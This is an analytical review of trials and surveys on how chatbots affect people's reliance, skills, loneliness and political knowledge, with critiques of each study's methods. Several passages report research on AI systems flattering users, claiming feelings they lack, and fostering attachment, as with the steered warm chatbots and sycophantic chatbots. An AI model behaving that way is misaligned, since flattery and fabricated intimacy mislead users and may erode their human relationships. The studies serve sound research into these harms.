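Luettgau and colleagues expected personalization to have a larger effect in commercial products, which may remember dozens of conversations. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller version of this at Google DeepMind. Participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's a profile based on a long survey, and the control group's started afresh each day. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five days.

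At the end, the researchers tested over-reliance with a task that has right and wrong answers. Participants listed alternative uses for a paperclip and could earn 10 cents for each valid use, up to 20, plus $2 if all 20 were valid. An AI assistant offered 20 suggestions. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and the researchers considered the other ten impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. They measured over-reliance by counting the impossible suggestions each participant included.

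Personalization made no clear difference to how many impossible suggestions people accepted. On average, people whose chatbot had a memory accepted 0.12 more than the control group, and people whose chatbot had a profile accepted 0.17 more. Each figure has a standard error of 0.20, so an increase of more than about 0.6 suggestions out of ten is unlikely. The memory group accepted about half a suggestion more from the plausible list, but this was one of many unplanned comparisons, and the researchers didn't correct for the number they made.

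The task is a weak test of misplaced belief. The instructions said there was no penalty for copying suggestions, so someone who had given up on the $2 bonus could paste in the whole list without losing anything. Deciding which advice people should reject is also hard, and the list of impossible uses is doubtful in places. It includes replacing a compass needle, which a magnetized steel paperclip can do.

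The more noticeable changes came with repeated use, in all three groups. Over the five days, participants rated the chatbot as more competent and useful, felt closer to it and became more willing to take its advice. Their willingness to take its advice rose by 0.08 scale points a day, or about 0.3 points from the first day to the fifth. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts.

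Akbulut and colleagues plausibly attribute these changes to repeated exposure, but the trial randomized personalization rather than exposure, and everyone talked to a chatbot every day. The daily topics also changed, and nearly a tenth of participants dropped out, possibly including those who liked the chatbot least. A comparison group that answered the same daily questions without talking to a chatbot would have provided a much stronger test of this explanation.

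On the first day, both personalized groups were less willing to take advice than the control group, by 0.34 and 0.39 points. This seems to conflict with the AISI trial, in which personal details made people slightly more likely to report following advice. But this trial measured willingness on the day, while the AISI trial measured what people said weeks later that they had done. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them too soon, although the chatbot with a memory had nothing stored on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that the instructions telling the chatbot to personalize its replies may explain the difference, in which case the result reflects how the prompt was worded.

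### What people can do once the AI is gone

Following a piece of advice affects one decision. But if relying on AI leaves people less able to do things themselves, they will have more reason to rely on it next time, and the effect could accumulate. Several recent trials therefore give people AI help for a while, take it away and test what they can do alone.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems. Half had access to GPT-5, which already had the solutions and would give one to anyone who typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The second experiment repeated this with an improved design, and the third used reading comprehension.

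| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI help could pass this test without knowing any arithmetic. This removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the remaining control group was probably better at fractions to begin with. The second experiment tested people before the AI was available, which removed similar shares of both groups. The gap shrank to about 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

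People who let GPT-5 solve the early problems had less practice than the control group, so the remaining difference may reflect a skill they failed to gain rather than one they lost. They may also have been less willing to make an effort once they no longer had the AI, especially as their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right. In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who said they had mostly asked for hints. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

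Liu and colleagues describe their results as cognitive evidence for "a 'gradual disempowerment' hypothesis". The experiments identify a way that relying on AI could lead to more reliance, but the AI sessions lasted about 10 to 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the effect might have disappeared by the next morning. The researchers say they don't know whether it lasts or builds up.

A trial in Argentina found no such harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults to diagnose a business problem and write to their boss about it, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. AI improved the work of less-educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and that of more-educated participants by 0.83. Everyone then answered further questions without AI. Those who had used it did no worse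 than the control group, and the less-educated among them did 0.17 standard deviations better than less-educated participants in the control group.

The two results are compatible because the follow-up in Argentina asked about the same business problem, while Liu and colleagues gave people new problems to solve. Participants in Argentina had to explain the problem's cause and recall details, and someone who had read a good AI diagnosis could remember it. Their pay also depended on performance, including in the follow-up, which gave them a reason to keep trying. Cruces and colleagues don't present their follow-up as a general test of whether people acquired a skill.

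Trials of learning have found clearer harms. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI understood the library less well and were no faster on average. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that their quiz scores were 17% lower. It also describes a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with a chatbot or by traditional means. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. This is some evidence of lasting harm, but the participants were learning the material for the first time.

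Evidence that experts lose skills they already have is much thinner. The best-known example comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, reports that the share of colonoscopies without AI in which 19 experienced doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% in the three months before the change to 22.4% in the three months after. The comparison was not randomized, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that other measures of detection didn't clearly fall. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) says that the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin do not in themselves establish durable skill loss.

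### How many decisions pass through AI

Researchers assigned and paid for the conversations in both the advice and persuasion trials. AISI's 75.6% is therefore the rate at which participants reported following advice after one such conversation. It does not measure how many decisions people take to a chatbot.

The rate at which people follow AI advice could fall while their reliance on it grows. Suppose a person asks a chatbot about ten decisions this year and follows its advice on eight of them. In a few years, she asks about 100 and follows it on 60. Her compliance has fallen from 80% to 60%, but she now makes 60 decisions on a chatbot's advice instead of eight. An advice trial could detect the fall in her compliance, but not the rise from ten questions to 100.

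## Attachment to AI and time spent with other people

People also return to chatbots for company, whether or not they take any advice. Some may keep wanting that company after it stops giving them much pleasure, which would be a form of emotional dependence. Their friends could also be affected, because time with a chatbot may replace time with them. Researchers have tested both possibilities by making chatbots warmer or more flattering, and by paying people to stop using them.

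### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish the pleasure something gives, which they call liking, from the drive to get it, which they call wanting. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in parts of the brain involved in reward. These rats never looked for food, but their faces showed the usual signs of enjoyment when researchers put something sweet in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food more without appearing to like it more.

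In 1993 Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on this distinction between wanting and liking. They proposed that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to the drug and to anything they associate with it, so wanting grows while liking stays the same or falls. Researchers therefore treat a gap between the two as a sign of dependence. Someone who plays a game more often may simply enjoy it more, but if she enjoys it less, something other than pleasure must be driving her. The sign isn't conclusive, because people also keep doing useful things they don't enjoy, such as physiotherapy.

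An older theory holds that addicted people take drugs mainly to avoid the distress of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but they doubt that distress is the main problem, because people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended. The disagreement matters for research on AI because researchers have so far measured wanting mainly with a question about distress.

### A dial for warmth

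*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the AISI and Oxford trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, in which researchers looked for a gap between liking and wanting among users. They needed versions of one chatbot that differed in warmth by known amounts, so they used a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activity.

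A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every word, or piece of a word, as a list of thousands of numbers. Kirk and colleagues changed these lists at layer 31 of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's original list, v is the steering vector, and λ sets the dose. If the first three numbers were 2, −1, 4 in h and 0.6, 0, −0.2 in v, a dose of 0.5 would change those in h to 2.3, −1, 3.9. The later layers use the changed numbers, and the model's replies become warmer. A negative dose makes them colder, and a dose of zero has no effect.

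To find v, the researchers used about 16,000 pairs of replies to the same message. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking, such as one that joked, claimed feelings or described experiences the model couldn't have had, and the other was formal and detached. An algorithm adjusted v, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until adding v made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely.

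Written instructions could also make a chatbot warmer, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a change of style, such as "act more like a tool", models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a trial, the steered model's stability keeps participants in the condition the researchers assigned.

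The vector changed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as warmth. The model's score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trial used only doses from −1 to +1, but its warmer chatbots were presumably also more sycophantic, and either quality could have produced the effects.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

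The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults through Prolific, matched to the census on age, gender and race. It randomly assigned them to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to emotional or political conversations, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier sessions. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% stayed to the end. A second trial, with 1,506 other people, used the same conditions but only one session, followed by a survey about a month later.

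The main comparison is between the two warm doses and the two cold ones, with outcomes on scales from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Warm minus cold, average | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 | Gap fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not clearly different from zero) | No clear change in the gap |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmth |
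| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmth |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 | Compared at the end, adjusting for the start |

Kirk and colleagues interpret the fall in engagement alongside the rise in sadness as liking and wanting moving in opposite directions. The fall is smaller than it first looks, because slightly more than half of the narrowing in the gap between warm and cold chatbots came from people getting used to the cold ones. Ratings of the warm chatbots dropped by 0.17 points a session, or about three points over the month, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points a session. The result is still a useful warning for developers, who often train models on people's reactions to single conversations, because first impressions overstate how much users will prefer a warm chatbot after a month.

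Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because a chatbot that claims to have a life of its own puts people off. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were getting warmer. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28, not far below the peak.

The warm chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, people with warm and cold chatbots had the same emotional health, a score based mainly on well-being, anxiety and depression (difference 0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05). Their social health, which covered loneliness and social ties, was about the same (0.04, interval −0.02 to 0.10). The intervals rule out all but small effects of warmth.

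These results don't show whether using a chatbot is better than using none, because both groups used one. The researchers addressed that question by comparing the month-long trial with the single-session trial, but they hadn't assigned people to the two trials at random. People who had talked about politics for a month had slightly better emotional health than people who had talked to the chatbot once, but people who had talked about their feelings for a month did not. The paper's summary that four weeks of AI use brought "no discernible benefit" therefore fits the emotional conversations better than the political ones.

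### What sadness at the end of a conversation measures

The researchers measured separation distress by asking people at the end of each week how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". People may feel the same way about the end of a holiday or a good television series without depending on either. Sadness rose even among people with cold chatbots, and most of the rise came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose both the chatbot and a daily paid task.

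Lost pay can't explain the six-point difference between the warm and cold groups, because both lost the same amount. A warmer chatbot does make people sadder when the conversations end, but it is uncertain whether that sadness is a sign of dependence.

Sadness at losing something would be an odd measure of wanting in Robinson and Berridge's theory, because it is closer to the withdrawal distress of the rival theory. Wanting in their sense needn't be conscious. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* also distinguishes the technical term from the everyday word. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They insisted that both were worthless but kept pressing the cocaine button more, which a questionnaire would have missed.

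Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing at once. Although saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, 44% did it. They had reported much more sadness than those who left (65.6 compared with 35.9), so reported sadness does predict something people do. But the rate of goodbyes was not clearly higher with warm chatbots than with cold ones, partly because people with the coldest chatbot said goodbye surprisingly often. Some people may have said goodbye only to be polite.

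The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting from it rose or fell over the month. They found that 23.0% became sadder while liking the chatbot less, and describe this pattern as a signal of dependency formation. Across the whole sample, sadness rose for about 68% and liking fell for about 41%, so if the two trends had been unrelated, about 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) would have shown both. Fewer did, so on the whole liking and sadness tended to rise or fall together.

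Warmth made the pattern more common. Kirk and colleagues estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 given warm, emotional conversations instead of cold, political ones. These estimates come from random assignment, so they are better evidence than the 23% figure. But the classification counts any rise or fall, however slight, so it can include people who became only a little sadder and a little more bored, which is far from addiction.

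Stronger evidence of dependence would come from observing whether people who are free to choose use the chatbot more than they intended, fail when they try to cut down, or neglect other things for it. Researchers can't observe this when they fix use at ten minutes a day. A smaller trial assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days, then followed up four weeks later. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games were more habit-forming at the follow-up. That habit may have been harmless, but the comparison shows why a study of attachment to AI also needs to measure how attached people become to other pastimes.

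The strongest evidence of wanting in the AISI trial is probably the wish for future AI companionship. After four weeks, this wish was 5.8 points higher among people who used warm chatbots than among those who used cold ones, but warmth in a single session made no clear difference a month later. The wish is a stated intention, and people may not act on it.

### Why heavy users were worse off

An earlier trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found less. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks. They varied the chatbot's mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and the type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

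None of the assigned conditions significantly affected any of the four outcomes, but the outcomes were consistently worse among participants who chose to use the chatbot more.

The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so a link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show that the use caused it. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone. Fifty participants are having a hard month, talk to it for 20 minutes a day and finish with a loneliness score of 3 out of 4. Another fifty are doing well, talk to it for five minutes a day and finish with a score of 2. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the chatbot caused the difference.

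Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would reduce the problem but not remove it. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both use the chatbot more and finish the month lonelier. Other research suggests that loneliness leads people to chatbots. In a study reported by PsyPost that surveyed the same people repeatedly, those who felt less socially connected tended to use chatbots more for company four months later, but more chatbot use wasn't followed by weaker social connection. On a narrower measure of loneliness, loneliness and chatbot use each seemed to predict the other. The researchers cautioned against drawing strong conclusions. To find out what heavy use does, a trial would have to assign the amount of use at random, for example by giving some people five minutes a day and others an hour.

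The trial found no effect from the assigned conditions, but it could easily have missed small effects. With about 327 people in each of three groups, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 0.15 standard deviations before any adjustment for starting scores. Lower sensitivity may explain why its result differs from that of the AISI trial, where emotional conversations increased people's reliance on the chatbot and their wish for future companionship.

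An average can also hide a few badly affected people. A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than three million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotion and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of those signs. If those users are also the most vulnerable, a trial of about a thousand ordinary adults will include very few of them.

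### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

A chatbot could reduce contact between people by taking up time they might have spent together, by answering questions they would otherwise have asked one another, or by making other people seem less rewarding by comparison. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tests the third possibility.

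The longest of the five studies recruited 1,400 Americans for three weeks. It randomly assigned them to a chatbot that agreed with them, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose situations in which agreement might do harm, such as wanting to end a friendship or neglecting sleep, so an effect of flattery was more likely to appear.

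People who used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The flattering chatbot also came closer to matching friends and family in making people feel understood. People felt more understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot and by 0.13 points with the flattering one.

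The drop in satisfaction is small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had registered satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. Only one of the four main outcomes showed a clear effect: people with the flattering chatbot had a weaker preference for friends and family over the AI as a source of personal advice. Flattery didn't clearly change how understood people felt by others, how open they were to being wrong, or how highly they rated themselves against the average person.

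The result for satisfaction compares a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. The study also had a group without AI, but that group filled in surveys only at the start and the end, and the questions about satisfaction and time with others apparently came in the weekly surveys. The gap could therefore have arisen because flattery made people less satisfied with their friends, or because the neutral chatbot made them more satisfied, perhaps by helping them see a quarrel from the other side.

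One of the shorter studies suggests how flattery from chatbots might eventually affect the time people spend with others, as well as their satisfaction. In it, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a flattering or neutral chatbot and then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. After the flattering chatbot, they expected to need more effort to be understood and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough, which would give them less reason to call a friend. Both effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations), and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't check whether participants later had the conversation they imagined.

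### Two weeks without AI

Trials that give people a chatbot can't easily show what AI has already displaced. Many people have used one for years, mostly for tasks unrelated to companionship. In a deactivation experiment, researchers instead pay existing users to stop for a while and compare them with users who carry on. Economists have used this design to study Facebook and Instagram.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 American ChatGPT users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. The one-day group was the control, and its break gave it a similar experience of being in a study about quitting AI. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

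Compared with the control group, people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and reported more social support (0.10) and more frequent contact in person (0.18). In short daily surveys, they reported meeting more people, and the difference from the control group grew over the two weeks. The difference in time spent socialising also grew, but the average difference could have been due to chance. Emotional state, general well-being and working hours didn't clearly change.

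Few participants had been using ChatGPT as a friend. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces contact by answering questions people would otherwise ask one another. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues instead of using AI. But only 7.7% of the written responses mentioned turning to people in this way, while 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives.

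The benefit of stopping did not vary with daily use. This fits less well with the explanation that AI displaces contact by taking up time or answering questions, because the heaviest daily users should then benefit most. The benefit was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, which could mean that AI had become a bigger part of their routines, or that early adopters differ from other users in some other way. Participants estimated their own time, so poor measurement may explain the lack of a pattern with daily use.

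The loneliness result is fragile. If the test was two-sided, the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. The researchers chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the one they found. Studies too small to detect an effect reliably tend to overestimate it when they do find it.

Uneven dropout may also have biased the results. About 86% of the treatment group completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 74% of the control group, probably because the treatment group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group only $5.71. If the people who left the control group had busier social lives, those who remained would make the control group look too lonely. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for the differences they could observe, but they couldn't adjust for a social life that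 had become busier since the last survey. The participants also knew they were giving up AI, and some may have expected to feel more connected as a result.

The effect was still there two weeks after the break ended, when loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations lower in the treatment group (interval roughly −0.30 to −0.03 by the same calculation). There is no good evidence that the effect had grown. People in the treatment group said they were using AI less than the control group, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no clear difference. If they had gone back to their old habits with AI, the lasting effect might have come from friendships they had picked up again during the break, or from how people answer questions about a study they have taken part in.

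### Adding AI, changing it and taking it away

The trials of loneliness and social contact seem to disagree, but most of them were answering different questions.

| Design | Comparison | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding AI | Daily companion chatbot or word games, 21 days | What happens when people start chatting with AI? | No overall effect on loneliness or relationships |
| Changing its manner | Warm or cold chatbot, four weeks | What does warmth do to people who use a chatbot either way? | More sadness at parting, no clear effect on social health |
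| Changing its manner | Flattering or neutral chatbot, three weeks | What does flattery do to them? | Slightly less satisfaction with others, same time together |
| Taking AI away | Two weeks or one day without AI assistants | What happens when established users stop? | Slightly less loneliness, more contact in person |

The first row comes from *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the original report of the word-game trial. The comparison group played word games each day, so the trial tests whether chatting with an AI is worse than another solitary pastime. If chatting and word games each took an hour away from time with friends, the trial would show no effect of the chatbot on social contact.

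The results of other trials that add AI also depend on what the AI is compared with. 404 Media describes one in which Li, Folk and colleagues tested whether daily text conversations could ease the loneliness of new college students. Some students texted a chatbot and others texted a randomly chosen person. Only the conversations with a person had a significant effect. So someone who texts a chatbot may become no lonelier than before, but still be lonelier than if she had spent that time with a person.

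Trials that vary only a chatbot's manner can't detect effects that all chatbots share. In the AISI trial, the warm and cold chatbots could both have reduced the time people spent with friends by the same amount, and comparing them would not have shown it.

Taking AI away from some participants comes closest to measuring the effect of AI as people now use it, because the control group keeps using any services they like for any purpose. This includes recipes, work problems and shopping, which a trial of companionship leaves out. That difference could explain why Zhao and colleagues found an effect on loneliness when the companion trial didn't. However, the companion trial was also much smaller and could have missed an effect of 0.10.

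But removing AI may not reverse the effects of adopting it. A person who has relied on ChatGPT for three years may no longer know which colleague to ask, and two weeks may be too short to find out. In that case the experiment would underestimate how much contact AI had displaced. It could also overestimate this if people made a special effort to see friends during the two weeks and would soon have stopped. And because participants gave up AI while most of their friends and colleagues kept it, the experiment measures the effect of one person stopping, which may differ from the effect of everybody stopping.

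### Who agrees to stop, and who is still there a year later

Deactivation experiments can only study people who are willing to stop. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, of whom 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week and 1,250 met all the conditions for taking part. Those who refused probably included many who need AI for their jobs and some who are deeply attached to it. The estimate of 0.10 therefore leaves out the people whose dependence is most concerning. Stopping might help them more, because AI has displaced more in their lives, or it might hurt them, because they have nobody else to talk to.

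If people refuse payment to stop using AI, researchers could raise the offer until each person accepts, which would show how much each wanted to keep using it. This would arguably measure wanting better than a question about sadness, because people would be making a choice with money at stake. The amount would still reflect usefulness as well as dependence, since a programmer might refuse $200 a week only because she would lose more than that in work.

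Two weeks is also a short time to study changes that take years. Paying people $40 a week to go without AI for a year would cost $2,080 each, and few people with office jobs could agree to it. Longer studies therefore usually observe what people choose to do. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, twice, about a year apart.

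People who used chatbots intensively at first tended to keep doing so, to use them more for companionship, and to share more about themselves. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This pattern is consistent with chatbots displacing time with other people, but the researchers asked about that time only in the second survey, so they can't tell which came first. Someone who lost touch with her friends after moving to a new city and then turned to a chatbot for company would show the same pattern.

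Only 439 people, or 37%, completed the second survey a year later. About 90% of participants completed the four-week AISI trial, and 80% completed the deactivation experiment's survey after two weeks without AI. People who had used chatbots more intensively or had higher well-being at the first survey were less likely to return for the second. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical model of who returned, but this correction can't show what happened to the people who left. If well-being fell by 0.2 standard deviations among those who returned and stayed the same among everyone else, the average fall for the original group would be 0.07.

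The study lost participants mainly because nearly 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific and could not be reached, rather than because they were bored with the study. Of the roughly 478 people who remained, about nine in ten took part again. Following people for years would therefore require a way to contact them outside Prolific, but its anonymity rules kept the researchers from collecting names or addresses.

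## Surveys and usage records as a complement to experiments

Surveys and usage records can help show how common an experience is in the wider population, which even a trial that kept every participant for years could not. Estimating AI's effect on a society requires both kinds of evidence, and both have to concern the same kind of encounter. In the AISI trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, for example, warmth made people about six points sadder when the week's conversations ended. That effect would matter far more in a country where a third of adults talked to warm chatbots every day than in one where hardly anyone did.

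### Counting emotional use

In a survey of 2,028 UK adults, the UK AI Security Institute found that 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. The margin of sampling error is about two percentage points for the 33% figure and about one for the 4% figure.

A larger error could come from who answered the survey. The month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots also enrolled 2,028 British adults matched to the census, so the survey was probably a questionnaire given to its participants. If so, everyone who answered had signed up to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month, and such people may well use AI more than other British adults, which would make the figures too high. The figures could also be too low, because some people are too embarrassed to admit that they confide in a chatbot.

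The institute also studied a Reddit forum with about 2.5 million members, devoted to the companion service Character.AI. The forum normally received about 33 posts an hour. During one outage of the service, the rate rose to roughly 1,000 an hour, and posts became more negative. Many people described anxiety, restlessness, lost sleep or neglected responsibilities, and some asked other users for support.

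An outage has an advantage over a survey because users don't choose when it happens. Unhappy people may be more likely to use companion apps, but their unhappiness doesn't cause outages, so a sudden change in what they write when one occurs is probably a reaction to the interruption. These users also weren't paid to use the chatbot, unlike participants in the trials.

The weakness of forum posts is that they come only from people with something to say. A thousand posts in an hour come from at most a thousand people, or 0.04% of the forum's members. Users who weren't bothered by the outage left no record, and some of those who posted may only have wanted to know whether the service was down for everyone. An outage at a popular online game might produce a similar surge. The posts therefore show that some users react strongly to losing a companion, but not what share of users do.

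*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) dealt with part of this problem by comparing posts from before and after another companion app removed a feature, and by running controlled experiments.

### Counting the tools people give to AI

People also hand tasks to AI agents, which use software tools to do things like send emails, edit files or move money. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 such tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, on 19,388 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting AI models to other software. "Action" tools, which change something outside the model rather than only reading or analysing information, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. The number of servers that could carry out payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

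This count bears more directly on gradual disempowerment than AISI's others because it concerns what people let AI do. It can give early warning that developers are equipping agents for a new kind of task. But downloads don't show how many decisions people hand over to AI. Stein could find download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. A developer who installs the same tool on 50 machines may be counted 50 times, and the count leaves out private tools, such as those a bank builds for its own agents.

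The main bias is towards programmers. Servers for software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of downloads, and Stein cautions that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. The method could also become less informative as agents improve. A payment tool has an obvious purpose, but an agent can use a tool that controls a web browser to pay a bill or file a planning objection, and download records don't distinguish between these uses. General-purpose tools like this grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. An agent that writes its own tools as it needs them wouldn't appear in the data.

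### A survey and a trial on the same question

AISI's clearest attempt to combine survey and experimental evidence is *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The study addresses a common worry that voters who ask chatbots about politics will end up misinformed. The researchers surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election, then ran trials with another 2,858 people.

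In the survey, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, said they had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs. The paper and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* both date this use to the week before the election. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes the information as "directly relevant to their electoral choice".

The questionnaire supports a weaker claim. It asked about any UK current affairs or political issue over the previous four weeks, so somebody who had asked a chatbot about a rail strike would count. Another question asked which sources respondents had used to find out about the same subjects over the same period. Only 9% chose chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search. The same people answered both questions, so the gap between this 9% and the 13% from the first question must come from how the questions prompted them.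 An estimate of roughly a tenth of voters in the month around the election is about as precise as this survey allows. Even that may be too high, because the researchers recruited respondents online.

About half of the people who had used chatbots for politics thought the replies had influenced their perspective. A trial gives better evidence of such influence than people's own impressions do.

In the main trial, 1,147 people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. They then researched two of the four subjects, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The two subjects each person hadn't researched served as a comparison.

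Doing research with a chatbot raised people's agreement with true statements by about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale and lowered their agreement with false ones by 0.18. For search, the figures were 0.08 and 0.10. These changes are small, and the gap between chatbots and search could easily be due to chance. In the researchers' statistical model, doing research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26 units, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13.

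Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search work equally well, but the trial wasn't precise enough to show this. They had decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 0.05 as negligible, and the interval for the difference extends well beyond that range in both directions. Chatbots could be anywhere from about a third worse than search to about half better, relative to the average benefit of 0.26. The trial does make it unlikely that these chatbots left people knowing less than when they started, which was the larger fear.

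Doing research also moved people towards progressive views on the four subjects, about as much with chatbots as with search. Because these effects cancel out when the two groups are compared, the researchers could detect the shift only by also asking people about subjects they hadn't researched.

In a second set of trials, with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to flatter participants or to persuade them of a position. Neither instruction clearly changed how well people told true statements from false ones. But the researchers told the persuasive chatbot to use only true information, so this result provides little evidence about campaigns that use false claims.

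### What the chatbot replaced

To combine the survey with the trial, researchers would also need to know what voters would have done without a chatbot, which the survey didn't measure. Suppose that 13 in every 100 voters research politics with a chatbot, and that research using either a chatbot or a search engine improves a person's knowledge by 0.25 points. If all 13 would otherwise have used a search engine, chatbots don't change average knowledge, but if they would have read nothing, chatbots raise the average across the 100 by about 0.03 points (13 × 0.25 / 100). The average might fall if they would otherwise have learned more by watching a good television debate.

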